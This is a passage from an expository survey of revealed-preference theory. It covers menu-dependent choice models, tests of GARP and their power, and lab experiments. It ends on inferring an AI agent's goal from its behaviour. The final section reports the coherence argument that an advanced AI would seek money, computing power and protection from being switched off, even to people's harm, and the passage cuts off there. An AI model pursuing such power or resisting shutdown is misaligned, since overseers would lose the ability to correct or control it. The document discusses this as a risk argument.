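with the same ranking for every menu. Choosing x now reveals that x is at least as good as y only if the norm permitted y. A guest who leaves the last apple therefore reveals nothing about whether they would like it. Bossert and Suzumura prove that a complete and transitive ranking exists if and only if the choices satisfy a version of the congruence axiom that considers only permitted options.

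Suppose a guest can take nothing or one of two apples, and the researcher knows that the guest never takes the last apple. The guest must take nothing whenever there is only one apple. If they take an apple from the full menu, they must take the same apple when they have to take one of the two. Only four of the 24 patterns meet these conditions. Two of them describe people who don't want an apple, and the standard theory allows these too. The other two describe polite people who do want one. The model therefore allows the behavior of Sen's guest, but it allows fewer patterns in total than the standard theory.

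This depends on knowing the norm. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restrictions on what it may forbid, because they want their method to work for any norm. A theorist who has already seen the choices can claim that a norm forbade every option the person didn't choose. Each menu then has one permitted option, and all 24 patterns fit, just as they do with menu-indexed options.

Another objection is that people sometimes break norms. Bossert and Suzumura's definition of a choice function requires that nobody chooses a forbidden option, so their model does not apply to a guest who is usually polite but takes the last apple after missing lunch. The theorist could reclassify that choice as permitted, but a theorist who does this after every lapse will never find the norm violated. The model uses the norm only to rule options out, but people can weigh manners against hunger.

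### Several rankings or several criteria

If the chooser may use different rankings on different menus, two rankings are enough to fit all 24 patterns. Kalai and colleagues distrust explanations that need many rankings, but they show that some very simple rules need many. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake needs log₂N rankings for N slices, rounded up, which is ten for 1,000 slices. A voter who always picks the median from an odd number of candidates needs between 9,400 and 9,901 rankings when there are 10,000 candidates in all, which is close to the maximum that any behaviour could require.

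Kalai and colleagues accept that the rankings they count can differ greatly from the intuitive explanation, because their method uses no information about what the options are. They mention people who order the second-cheapest wine on the list. Anyone who knows the options are wines can guess that these people think the cheapest is undrinkable.

In *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007), Manzini and Mariotti restrict how the criteria work together. Their chooser applies two criteria to every menu, always in the same order. The first removes some options, and the second selects from those that remain. Neither criterion has to compare every pair of options, but together they must leave exactly one option.

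In their example, a commuter chooses between routes A, B and C by comparing traffic first and then length. Suppose A is five miles long, B six and C four. B clearly has less traffic than C, but the commuter cannot compare A's traffic with that on the other two. The commuter's choices between pairs of routes then form a cycle: A over B because it is shorter, B over C because it has less traffic, and C over A because it is shorter. When all three routes are open, the commuter rules out C because B has less traffic, then chooses A over B because it is shorter.

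Manzini and Mariotti prove that two such criteria exist if and only if the choices satisfy two conditions:

- **Expansion:** if someone picks x from each of two menus, they also pick x from the two menus combined.
- **Weak WARP:** if someone picks x over y from the pair, and also picks x from some larger menu containing y, they do not pick y from any menu in between.

Under the second condition, if a diner orders steak when the only alternative is fish, and also orders steak from a menu of steak, fish and a long list of pizzas, then the diner does not order fish from a menu of steak, fish and a short list of pizzas.

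With three options, the model allows 12 of the 24 possible patterns. Six are the standard ones, and in the other six the choices from pairs form a cycle. The model excludes the 12 patterns in which one option wins both of its pairs but loses when all three are available. Adding more criteria would not allow any of these, because the first criterion that separates the pairwise winner from a rival always eliminates the rival.

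Manzini and Mariotti's model excludes the choices of Sen's guest, who declines either apple when it is the only one but takes an apple when there are two. It also excludes the diner who switches to steak tartare when frogs' legs are on the menu, if the diner prefers chicken to frogs' legs. A model that distinguishes options by the size of the menu allows both people's choices and excludes only the six patterns with circular pairs, all of which Manzini and Mariotti's model allows. Models that admit context therefore differ in the kind of context they admit, as well as in how much.

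Studies have found circular choices in both people and birds. *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2005) cites an experiment with three alternatives in which 64% of the subjects made at least one circular set of choices. It also cites a study of gray jays, which could fetch one raisin from 28 cm down a tube, two from 42 cm or three from 56 cm. Every bird preferred one raisin to two and two to three, but none preferred one to three. These findings are a reason to use a model that allows circular choices, but they do not show that the people or the birds applied two criteria in order. Testing that also requires choices from larger menus. Even then, several pairs of criteria may fit the same choices, so a researcher may confirm the procedure without learning whether the commuter looked first at traffic.

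### Limited attention

People may also make apparently inconsistent choices because they do not notice everything on the menu. In *Revealed Attention* (2012), Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay suppose that a person has one fixed ranking but applies it only to the options they notice. If they could notice any subset of any menu, a defender could say that they noticed only what they chose, and everything would fit. The model therefore has a restriction:

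if someone does not notice x on a menu, removing x does not change which other options they notice.

This lets a researcher infer preferences without observing attention. Suppose a shopper picks laptop a from {a, b, c} but picks c from {a, c}. Removing b changed the choice, so the shopper must have noticed b and preferred a to it. If the shopper also picks b from {a, b, d} but d from {b, d}, the same reasoning shows they prefer b to a. The model therefore rules out this combination of choices.

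The example needs four laptops because with three options the model allows all 24 patterns of choice. Any of these patterns fits if the person ranks the option chosen from all three highest, notices all three when they are offered together, and notices only the chosen option in each pair. This satisfies the restriction, although it is odd that the person would notice more when there is more to look at. If a guest takes one of two apples but takes none when there is only one, the model implies that the guest preferred the apple they took to the identical one they left, which shows that a model can fit someone's choices and still be wrong about the reasons for them.

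Lim (2020), in *Essays in Decision Theory*, studies choices in sequence and assumes that people remain aware of what they have chosen before. Under this assumption, a shopper who buys tea one week and coffee the next, while tea is still available, must be aware of both and prefer coffee. The model therefore rules out a later switch back to tea while coffee is available. Lim shows that switches like the one from tea to coffee can identify preferences where the usual models of limited attention cannot.

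*Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson 2005) models people who notice the options but may not perceive all their own preferences between them. If they perceive a preference on a large menu, they also perceive it on any smaller menu that contains both options, but they may miss on a large menu a preference they perceive on a smaller one. With some further conditions, the chooser accepts every option whose utility reaches a threshold, which may vary with the menu. In Tyson's example, options w, x, y and z have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. The chooser accepts x, y and z when all four are available, but only z when w is missing. This violates condition α, since x is acceptable on the larger menu but not on the smaller one. But when two options are both available on two menus, the chooser can't accept only the first on one menu and only the second on the other, because the first would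 need both a higher and a lower utility than the second. To use this restriction, a researcher must know every option the person would have accepted. If the researcher sees only one choice from each menu, a low enough threshold is consistent with any choices.

### Frames and reference points

Sometimes two occasions have the same menu and differ only in its presentation. For example, an employee may keep whichever insurance plan is the default on the form. Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein (2008) record each occasion as a menu together with a frame, such as the default. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List 2016) discusses a version in which each frame has its own ranking, and the person picks the option on the menu that ranks highest under the current frame.

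If the researcher records the frame, the standard theory applies within each frame. With three options and two frames, there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible patterns of choice, of which the theory allows 36. If the researcher doesn't record the frame, a defender can say that every menu came with its own, and the model then allows any pattern of choice.

Salant and Rubinstein define a frame as something that should not matter to a rational assessment of the options. Calling the default a frame therefore implies that a plan is the same option whether or not it is the default. An employee who reads the default as the employer's recommendation might disagree, because a recommendation is evidence about the plan's quality. A theorist deciding whether to treat something as a frame or as part of the option thus faces the same question that Broome's principle raises.

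Reference points raise a similar problem. A reference point is the outcome from which a person measures gains and losses, and researchers usually cannot observe it. Freeman (2016), in *Preferred Personal Equilibrium and Simple Choices*, proves that without restrictions on reference points, any choices fit the model. Let the reference point on each menu be whatever the person chose, and give an option utility 1 if it is the reference point and 0 otherwise. This proof is almost the same as the one for menu-indexed options.

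Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin restrict the reference point by assuming that it is what the person expected to choose, and that the expectation is correct. Freeman gives an example in which losses hurt three times as much as gains please. The person can have $1,000 for certain or toss a coin for $2,900. Someone who expects the $1,000 values it at 1,000 and values the coin toss at

1,450 + ½(1,900) − ½(3 × 1,000) = 900.

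They therefore take the $1,000 as planned. Now the menu also offers a gamble with a half chance of nothing, a quarter chance of $2,000 and a quarter chance of $4,100. Someone who expects $1,000 values this gamble at 1,050, so they know they would abandon a plan to take the $1,000. They would stick to a plan to toss the coin or a plan to take the new gamble, and they prefer the coin toss. Adding the gamble therefore makes them switch from the $1,000 to the coin toss, even though they don't take the new gamble.

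Freeman shows that this model is a special case of choice by two criteria. The first removes plans the person would not stick to, and the second ranks the rest. The model must therefore satisfy Expansion and Weak WARP, even though nobody observes the person's expectations.

Lim's other model uses a fixed order to determine which option on each menu is the reference point. WARP must hold among menus that share a reference point. With three options, this allows ten of the 24 patterns if the researcher knows which option comes first in the order, and 18 if the researcher must infer it from the choices. For gambles, Lim assumes that the reference point is the safest option and that a safer reference point makes people more cautious. In a laboratory experiment with Silvio Ravaioli, adding a safer option made people more cautious even when they did not choose it, while adding a riskier one had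 no detectable effect.

### Properties and reasons

Dietrich and List try to describe what the chooser sees in the options. They start with a set of options, a set of contexts and a choice function. A context is a menu, perhaps together with other features of the setting, such as background music. A property is a feature of an option in a context. It may depend only on the option, as "low-fat" does for a yoghurt, only on the context, as "chocolate is on offer" does, or on both, as "not the last of its kind" does.

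The theorist first lists the properties that might matter. An explanation of someone's choices then has two parts. One states which of the listed properties motivate the person in each context. The other is a single ranking of bundles of properties, which is the same in every context. If x_K is the bundle of motivating properties that option x has in context K, then

C(K) = {x in K : x_K ≽ y_K for every y in K}.

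Two options are the same to the chooser if they have the same motivating properties. The properties that motivate the chooser can differ between two contexts only if the contexts differ in some listed property. A theorist who says that someone cared about manners on Monday but not on Tuesday has to name a difference between the two days.

The last-apple case needs only two properties, "fruit" and "polite", where taking something is polite unless it is the last of its kind. Taking nothing is always polite.

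| Bowl | Taking nothing | Taking an apple | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One apple | {polite} | {fruit} | Nothing |
| Two apples | {polite} | {fruit, polite} | An apple |

The ranking {fruit, polite} ≻ {polite} ≻ {fruit} explains both choices. The guest has the same motives and the same ranking throughout, but an apple has different properties in the two bowls.

Dietrich and List describe a version in which fruit also comes in three sizes. Polite Pauline ranks any polite choice above any impolite one, and among equally polite choices she takes the largest. From two small apples and one big banana, she takes a small apple. Weak-willed William chooses as Pauline does unless a chocolate-covered pear is available. Its smell makes him ignore politeness and take the biggest fruit.

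William breaks the norm, and the model can predict when he will do so. It can also describe a guest whose manners have limits. Suppose someone's ranking includes

{medium, polite} ≻ {big} ≻ {small, polite}.

This guest will take the last big apple if the only polite choice is a small fruit, but not if the polite choice is a medium one. Bossert and Suzumura's model cannot describe this guest, because it discards the last apple before comparing it with anything.

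#### The conditions on behaviour

Dietrich and List state exactly which choices have an explanation of this kind. Relative to a given list of properties, the choices must satisfy two conditions:

- If two options in a context have the same listed properties, the person chooses both or neither.
- If a bundle is available in a context, and the person's choices reveal it to be at least as good as every other bundle available there, then the person chooses it.

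A choice reveals one bundle to be at least as good as another if the person chose the first in some context where the second was available. The second condition implies that if two contexts offer the same bundles, the person must choose the same bundles in both. Pauline chose a small apple over the only banana, which was big, so the condition commits her to taking a small banana when there are two small bananas and one big apple. If she took the big apple instead, size, politeness and chocolate could not explain her choices. Dietrich and List do not require the ranking of bundles to be transitive, so a theorist who wants transitivity has to add it.

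These conditions rule out most patterns of choice in the last-apple case. Suppose we record everything the guest would be content to take from each menu. Each pair of options has three possible answers, and the full menu of nothing and two apples has seven, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 patterns. With only "fruit" and "polite" on the list, the guest must treat the two apples alike. The guest can rank the last apple above, below or level with nothing, and can separately do the same for an apple that is not the last. This leaves nine patterns, including the polite guest's, compared with 13 under the standard theory.

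The result changes if the theorist may list any property. Dietrich and List consider properties so specific that each belongs to one option in one context, such as "being this apple in this bowl". If the list includes all such properties, their framework can explain every choice function, and they agree that this makes it a tautology. They regard the list of properties, like the standard theory's list of options, as an auxiliary hypothesis, and compare it to Vulcan, a planet the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed to reconcile Mercury's orbit with Newton's theory.

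A good auxiliary hypothesis must be testable independently of the observation it was introduced to explain. Astronomers could look for Vulcan through a telescope, but the only way to check for "being this apple in this bowl" is to see what the guest takes. Politeness is more like Vulcan, because we can ask the guest or the host about table manners.

We may still have to ask people about their motives. Dietrich and List prove that for any explanation in which motives change with the context, another with fixed motives fits the same choices. For example, we can say that chocolate makes William forget his manners, or that he always considers size, politeness and whether chocolate is on offer, and ranks size above politeness only when there is chocolate. They suggest using people's own reports, physiological data and simplicity to decide between such explanations.

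#### Choices in new contexts

The standard theory cannot predict what Pauline will do with mangoes if she has never chosen among them, because her ranking of fruit does not include them. Dietrich and List's model can predict that she will leave the last mango, because it ranks properties rather than fruit. They describe three ways to make such predictions, each bolder than the one before.

The cautious method predicts a choice only if the new context offers exactly the same bundles of listed properties as one the researcher has already seen. Two small mangoes and a big papaya offer the same bundles as two small apples and a big banana, so the method predicts that Pauline will take a mango. The prediction is correct if some explanation using the listed properties holds for all her choices, old and new.

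Suppose the list also includes "organic", which has not affected her choices, and all the new fruit is organic. The bundles are no longer the same, so the cautious method makes no prediction. The next method compares only the properties that motivate her, and again predicts a mango. This prediction could be wrong if organic fruit matters to her in some comparison the researcher has not seen.

The boldest method also ignores differences between contexts that the researcher has not found to affect her motives. If the list includes "candlelit" and the researcher has never watched her eat by candlelight, the method assumes candlelight makes no difference. If candlelight affects her as chocolate affects William, the method will fail. Watching her in many different settings reduces this risk.

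As with menu-indexed options, the highly specific properties that make the framework fit everything leave these methods with nothing to predict.

### What the theorist has to fix in advance

The models differ in what the theorist specifies before seeing the choices and what he or she infers from them. The table assumes one choice from each menu of two or three options. Its example for Dietrich and List's model is the diner who trusts the steak tartare only if frogs' legs are on the menu.

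| Model | Specified in advance | Worked out from the choices | Patterns allowed out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | The options | One ranking | 6 |
| Baigent and Gaertner | The rule against taking a unique best option | One ranking | 6 |
| Bossert and Suzumura | The norm against taking the last apple | One ranking | 4 |
| Bossert and Suzumura | No particular norm | The norm and one ranking | 24 |
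| Kalai and colleagues | The number of rankings (two) | The rankings and when each applies | 24 |
| Manzini and Mariotti | Two criteria in a fixed order | The criteria | 12 |
| Masatlioglu and colleagues | The restriction on attention | What the person notices and one ranking | 24 |
| Salant and Rubinstein | The frame on each occasion | One ranking for each frame | 6 in each frame |
| Lim | The reference option | A ranking for each reference point | 10 |
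| Lim | That a fixed order determines the reference point | The order and the rankings | 18 |
| Dietrich and List | The dishes, and whether frogs' legs are on the menu | Motives and a ranking of bundles | 10 |
| Dietrich and List | Every property, however specific | Motives and a ranking of bundles | 24 |

The theorist does not have to know in advance exactly what influences the chooser. Manzini and Mariotti infer both criteria from the choices, and their model still excludes half the patterns. Standard theorists likewise infer the ranking from the choices. In both cases the theorist limits the possible explanations beforehand and does not add to them when one fails. Dietrich and List (2013) make the same point in *Reason-Based Rationalization* when they say that the shorter their list of properties is, the fewer patterns of choice they can explain.

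Besides fixing the additions in advance, the theorist has to describe the options so that the same option, or the same bundle of properties, can appear on more than one menu. Otherwise the theorist could announce before the experiment that every option on every menu is different.

A theorist who thinks of manners only after the guest has left the last apple can still propose a norm, but cannot count that choice as evidence for it. The evidence has to come from other choices, such as whether the guest eats a lone pear. If the guest eats it, the theorist may suggest that the norm covers only apples, but that proposal needs its own test, with apples in another bowl.

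## How much behaviour the tests on fixed goods rule out

When the options are baskets of goods, a record of purchases can contradict the claim that one ranking accounts for all of them, but in practice it may have almost no chance of doing so. If a household's income rises every year and relative prices hardly move, it can always afford last year's basket with money to spare, and could never have afforded this year's basket before. No purchases could then violate GARP, so even a household that chose its groceries at random would pass.

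### Claims that data can refute

Some parts of utility theory have no empirical content even when the goods are fixed. In *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010) weaken a theory just enough that a finite set of data could refute every remaining claim. They call the result the theory's falsifiable closure and treat it as the theory's empirical content.

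For utility theory, this means dropping the claim that the ranking has a utility function. A ranking that uses a second quantity only to break ties has no utility function, but no one could detect this from a finite record of choices. So "she maximizes a utility function" and "she chooses by a complete and transitive ranking" have the same empirical content.

The main theorem of Chambers and colleagues is that axioms of a single form express everything in a theory that data can refute:

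for all x, y, z, …, not (one observation and another observation and …).

Each item in the brackets must be something the researcher could observe. When a person always chooses exactly one option, WARP has this form: for all x and y, not (x P y and y P x). SARP is an infinite list of such axioms, one for each length of cycle.

This requirement is stricter than Karl Popper's idea that universal statements are the falsifiable ones. "All swans are white" is universal, but nobody could refute it unless they could observe that a swan is not white. Universal indifference likewise cannot be refuted if a researcher can observe that x is at least as good as y, but never that it is not.

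An axiom like WARP can rule out behaviour only if the same option x can appear in two observations, and a menu-indexed option never does. The theorem takes as given which observations involve the same x, so it cannot be used to decide whether coffee in a red tin and coffee in a blue tin are one option.

Chambers and colleagues also show that two claims can have more empirical content together than separately. For example, one claim might be that a shopper regards the coffee in a red tin and a blue tin as the same good, and the other that the shopper never reverses a choice between goods. If the second claim refers to goods as the shopper sees them, and the researcher observes only purchases, no purchase can refute either claim alone. But if the shopper chooses the red tin over tea and then tea over the blue tin, the two claims can't both be true.

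*General revealed preference theory* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2017) gives a general answer to Boland's worry that nobody can check infinitely many utility functions. Some theories could be described by universal axioms if we could observe their hidden parts, such as the ranking in the chooser's mind. The paper proves that universal axioms about the observable parts alone also describe these theories. For example, universal axioms can state that a hidden ranking compares every pair of options, is transitive and agrees with every observed choice. SARP is the corresponding condition on the choices alone. If a computer can list the original axioms, a procedure can also detect any data set inconsistent with the theory in a finite number of steps.

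The result does not cover every theory with hidden parts. Chambers and colleagues give the example of a theory that every man in an infinite population can be matched with exactly one woman, but the matching is unobservable. The theory requires that a partner exist for each man, so its axioms would not be universal even if the matching were observable, and no finite data could refute it.

### Comparisons with random choice

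A theory that rules out some behaviour may rule out a little or a lot. Suppose a shopper spends £12 a week on apples and pears. Apples cost £3 and pears £4 in week 1, and the prices swap in week 2. A shopper who buys one apple and 2¼ pears in week 1, then 2¼ apples and one pear in week 2, violates GARP, because each basket would have cost only £10.75 in the other week. Apart from borderline cases, the shopper violates GARP only if, in both weeks, less than three-sevenths of the money goes on whichever fruit is cheaper that week.

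If the shopper divided the money at random, with every division equally likely, the probability of this would be

3/7 × 3/7 = 9/49,

or about 18%. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed judging tests in this way. Using the prices and budgets that the consumer actually faced, the researcher calculates how often a random chooser would violate GARP. Gary Becker had discussed random choice as an alternative to rational choice in 1962, and Crawford and De Rock describe Bronars's method as still the most popular.

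The economist Reinhard Selten approached the question from the other side, by measuring the share of all possible behaviour that a theory permits. In the example this share, the Selten area, is 40/49, or about 0.82. Selten argued from a set of axioms that a theory's success should be measured by

r − a,

where r is the share of people who pass the test and a is the area. If 95% of households pass a test that permits 95% of possible behaviour, the theory scores zero. If 60% pass a test that permits 10%, it scores 0.5, although more households have failed.

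Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, brought Selten's measure to tests of consumer behaviour. They observed that when purchases pass, it is hard to know whether the theory has succeeded or "almost anything goes". Using a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers, they concluded that taking the area into account can radically change our view of how well the theory performs.

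A pass is weaker evidence when the area is large, that is, when the test permits most possible behaviour. But if a household violates GARP on a test that permits 99% of behaviour, it is still false that one unchanging ranking of baskets accounts for its purchases.

Both methods also need a definition of random choice. Spreading the probability evenly over the budget line is simple, but few people shop like that. Crawford and De Rock mention an alternative by James Andreoni and colleagues, who draw the random choices from those that people actually made. In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) reverse the burden of proof by starting from the hypothesis that the consumer behaves randomly, which they represent by permuting the data. They accept that the consumer approximately maximizes utility only if the evidence is strong enough to reject random behaviour.

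### More goods and fewer violations

*The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) proves that the theory eventually becomes less demanding as the shopping list grows, even though the shopper has more trade-offs to keep consistent. In the paper's illustration with two budgets, the area is 40/49 (about 0.82) with two goods, the same as for the apples and pears, and rises to about 0.95 with a third good.

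We can see the reason by extending the example. Suppose the shop sells 24 kinds of fruit. Twelve cost £3 and twelve cost £4 in week 1, and the prices swap in week 2. The fruits that were cheap in week 1 now cost 4/3 as much, and the others cost 3/4 as much. The average of these ratios is

½(4/3 + 3/4) = 25/24,

which is more than one. A shopper who spread £12 evenly over all the fruits in one week could therefore not afford the same basket in the other. To violate GARP, the shopper must again spend less than three-sevenths of the money on the cheaper fruits in both weeks.

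With two fruits, a random division of the money does this in a given week 43% of the time. With 24 fruits, this falls to about 24%, because most ways of dividing money among that many goods put roughly half of it on each set of twelve. Crawford and Tian compare this to tossing coins, where a hundred tosses are much less likely than two to produce a very uneven share of heads. The area in the example rises from 82% with two fruits to about 94% with 24 and more than 99% with 100.

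The general proof applies the same reasoning to cycles of any length. Whether the shopper could have afforded one basket when buying another depends on an average of price ratios, weighted by how much of the money went on each good. Crawford and Tian show that if relative prices vary, every possible cycle includes at least one step where the unweighted average is above one. To complete the cycle, the shopper must tilt spending towards goods with low ratios by enough to bring the weighted average down to one or less. As the number of goods grows, the share of possible baskets with such a tilt shrinks exponentially. If T is the fixed number of purchases and K the number of goods, the area satisfies

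area ≥ 1 − C exp(−cK),

where C is the number of possible cycles among T purchases and c is a positive constant. The theorem assumes that price ratios stay within fixed limits and that relative prices keep varying as goods are added. It does not imply that every additional good raises the area.

Crawford and Tian simulated how quickly the area rises with the number of goods at realistic prices. They matched the spread of prices to records of nearly a million grocery transactions by 2,100 households in and around Denver between 1993 and 1995. With ten purchases, the area passes 0.9 at nine goods and 0.95 at eleven. At 24 goods it is 0.9996, so only four in 10,000 random choosers would fail. With 50 purchases, the area still reaches 0.95 at 20 goods.

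Researchers can recover some of the lost content by dividing the goods into groups and assuming separability for each group. Additive separability, which is stronger than the weak form, also requires that the household's total utility is the sum of the utilities it gets from each group. Crawford and Tian give these areas for 24 goods and ten purchases:

| Grouping of the goods | Weak separability | Additive separability |
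|---|---|---|
| Three groups of eight | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Six groups of four | 0.07 | 0.005 |

The areas for weak separability are upper bounds, because nobody knows a fast way to check the full condition.

The extra content comes from the assumption about groups, so a household that fails may still have one consistent ranking of all 24 goods. For example, it may want less butter when it buys less bread, even though the researcher has put them in different groups. Crawford and Tian averaged their results over random groupings, so the small areas do not depend on the groups making sense. A researcher who uses groups to test a household needs an independent reason for the grouping, just as a theorist needs a reason for treating two options as the same.

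The areas also depend on giving equal weight to every way of dividing the money. Suppose a shopper picks one fruit at random each week and spends all £12 on it. In the example with swapped prices, this shopper violates GARP whenever they pick a dearer fruit in both weeks. That happens a quarter of the time, whether there are two fruits or 24. An area of 0.9996 therefore means that the theory permits nearly all ways of dividing the money, most of which spread it thinly over many goods, not that 99.96% of careless shoppers would pass.

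Adding goods differs from redescribing options. In Crawford and Tian's result, each fruit remains the same good from week to week, and some purchases still violate GARP however many fruits there are. With menu-indexed options, no purchases can violate GARP, so the area is exactly one. More observations help when the goods are fixed, since each new budget creates more chances for a violation, but they don't help when the options are menu-indexed.

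Adding a good and dating the options can look alike in the data. A researcher might replace the entry "coffee" with separate entries for coffee in red tins and coffee in blue tins. If the shop sells both tins every week, the researcher has added a good. If it sells only red tins in week 1 and only blue tins in week 2, the new entries are in effect dated options, and the researcher has no week 1 price for the blue tin. Varian's result on unknown prices shows how much empirical content missing prices can remove.

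### Experiments with chosen budgets

In a laboratory, researchers can set budgets that cross, and can collect all the choices before anyone's tastes are likely to change. Sippel (1997), in *An Experiment on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, gave students in Bonn ten order sheets with different prices and budgets. The eight goods included coffee, orange juice, sweets, magazines and a computer game. Sippel drew one sheet at random, and the student spent an hour in the laboratory with only the goods ordered on that sheet.

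Under this design, there is good reason to count coffee on one sheet and coffee on another as the same good. No student would receive goods from more than one sheet, so a taste for variety gave students no reason to order coffee on one and juice on the next.

In the first of two experiments, Sippel found that 11 of 12 students violated WARP. For six of them, the only violation was that they had ordered different baskets on two sheets that offered the same choices. They may have been indifferent between the two baskets, which GARP allows, so only five students violated GARP. In the second experiment, 19 of 30 students violated GARP. The ten sheets formed 45 pairs, but the median student in that experiment violated GARP only once.

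Researchers often measure the size of a violation with Afriat's efficiency score. The shopper who spent £5 in both May and June could each time have bought the other month's basket for £4. The contradiction disappears if we assume that each purchase reveals a preference only over baskets costing less than 80% of what the shopper spent, so the score is 0.8. A score of one means there are no violations, or that an arbitrarily small adjustment would remove them.

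Most of the violations in Sippel's experiments were small by this measure. In the second experiment, 22 students violated SARP, but the number falls to three if a purchase counts as evidence only against baskets that were at least 5% cheaper. Sippel points out that this allowance also makes the test much weaker, because the researcher ignores many comparisons. So a student with a high score has done well only if random choosers would usually score lower.

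In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) made this comparison with a much larger experiment. They recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue account and a red one. The rate at which they could exchange blue points for red ones changed from round to round. At the end, the computer picked a round and an account at random, and participants received one euro for every four points they had put in that account in that round.

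Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 random choosers, all of whom violated GARP. The real participants averaged a score of 0.881, compared with 0.659 for the simulated ones. More than half of the participants scored above 0.925, compared with only about 5% of the random choosers. But only 269 participants, or 22.8%, had no violations. Taken strictly, the claim that people maximize utility is false of most participants on this domain, but it describes them much better than random choice does.

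Choi and colleagues also found that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. This doesn't show causation, but the correlation would be surprising if the scores reflected only how the researchers had described the options.

#### Treating two allocations as equivalent

GARP permits some odd behaviour in this experiment. A participant who puts every point in the blue account, whatever the exchange rate, gets a perfect score, because those choices maximize the number of blue points. But the computer is equally likely to pick either account, so when the exchange rate favours red, this participant accepts a smaller prize for no better chance of winning it. Of the 1,182 participants, 29 almost always put everything in the same account.

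Choi and colleagues add a stricter test. For each choice a participant made, they add its mirror image, with the colours of the accounts and the exchange rate reversed. If someone chose 20 blue points and 41 red ones, the added choice has 41 blue points and 20 red ones. Someone who always chooses blue therefore also appears to choose red on the reversed budgets, which produces serious violations. The average score falls from 0.881 to 0.733.

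The stricter test rules out more behaviour because it treats an allocation and its mirror image as equally good. There is a strong reason to do so, since both give the same chances of the same amounts of money. A defender could reply that a participant simply likes blue, and the original choices could not disprove this. Choi and colleagues regard a choice that gives up money for nothing as a mistake, so their stricter test relies on a judgement about which differences should matter, as Broome's principle does.

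#### Another person's payoff as a good

If the options are amounts of money for oneself and more is better, anyone who gives money away contradicts the theory. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, ask whether such people could still have a well-behaved ranking. In their version of the dictator game, a participant divides money with another person, and the total and the cost of giving change from one decision to the next. Each option is a pair of payoffs, one for each person, so the other person's payoff is a second good with its own price.

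Under this redescription, many patterns of choice would still refute the theory. Suppose a participant has £12, can give it away pound for pound, and splits it equally. In the next decision the participant has £9, and the other person receives £2 for every £1 given up. The participant could give up £3, so that both would again have £6, but gives up only £1, keeping £8 and leaving the other person with £2. Those payoffs would have cost only £10 in the first decision, so the participant chose £6 each over them with £2 to spare. The second decision reverses that preference, so the two choices violate GARP. A participant who keeps everything both times satisfies GARP, and so does one who chooses £6 each both times.

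Andreoni and Miller report that more than 98% of participants made choices consistent with utility maximization. This result counts against the idea that giving is irrational in the economist's sense. Unlike the claim that every giver earns "psychic profit", it was testable, because the participants could have made inconsistent choices.

Whether this description works depends on what givers care about. Someone might give up £1 instead of £3 in the second decision because a £2 gift that costs only £1 already looks generous. Such a person cares about how the gift compares with its cost, which a pair of payoffs does not record. To include that comparison, the researcher would have to describe the gift together with the price of giving, so that £6 each in the first decision and £6 each in the second would count as different options.

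## What an AI system's inferred goal depends on

An engineer who infers a machine's goal from its behaviour has to decide what the goal could be about, just as Andreoni and Miller had to decide what participants who gave money away might care about. The goal might concern where the machine ends up, what it does on the way, or the whole history of both. This decision determines which behaviour counts as maximizing.

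### Four policies for a machine with two states

Suppose a machine is always in state A or state B, and at each step it can stay where it is or move to the other state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, so the machine has four fixed policies. In reinforcement learning, developers train an agent to collect as much reward as possible, and a reward function assigns a number to each step. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is

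r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If the reward can depend on both the state and the action, each of the four policies is the unique best one for some reward function. The proof is the same as the menu-indexing proof, with states in place of menus. The engineer assigns a reward of 1 to the action the policy takes in each state and 0 to every other action. A machine that follows the policy then earns 1 at every step, while any other policy earns 0 in at least one state.

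Now suppose the reward depends only on the state, and is a in A and b in B. The machine collects the reward for its present state whatever it does, and it can reach either state next. If V(A) and V(B) are the best totals it can get from each starting point, and M is the larger of the two, then

V(A) = a + γM and V(B) = b + γM, so V(A) − V(B) = a − b.

If a is greater than b, the best action is always the one that leads to A. These are the totals when a = 1, b = 0 and γ = 0.9:

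| Policy | Action in A | Action in B | Total from A | Total from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head for A | Stay | Move | 10 | 9 |
| Head for B | Move | Stay | 1 | 0 |
| Always stay | Stay | Stay | 10 | 0 |
| Always move | Move | Move | 5.26 | 4.74 |

If a is greater than b, heading for A is the only policy that does best from both starting points, and if b is greater, heading for B is the only one. "Always stay" and "always move" are optimal only when the two states are worth the same, in which case every policy is optimal. An engineer who sees the machine always move can therefore reject the claim that it maximizes discounted reward where one state is worth more than the other.

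That conclusion depends on what counts as a state. If the engineer treats "A, having just come from B" and "A, having stayed in A" as different states, then rewarding every state the machine reached by moving makes "always move" the unique optimum again.

### Coherence and dangerous goals

This example bears on a well-known argument that advanced AI will be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent". A powerful agent would have removed any inconsistency that left it worse off, such as the stamp collector's circle, so it would look to us as if it maximized expected utility. Many people inferred that such an agent would have goals in the ordinary sense, and would therefore seek money, computing power and protection from being switched off, which help with most goals, even if that harmed us. Grace (2021), in *Coherence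 arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, uses "goal-directed" for an agent that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

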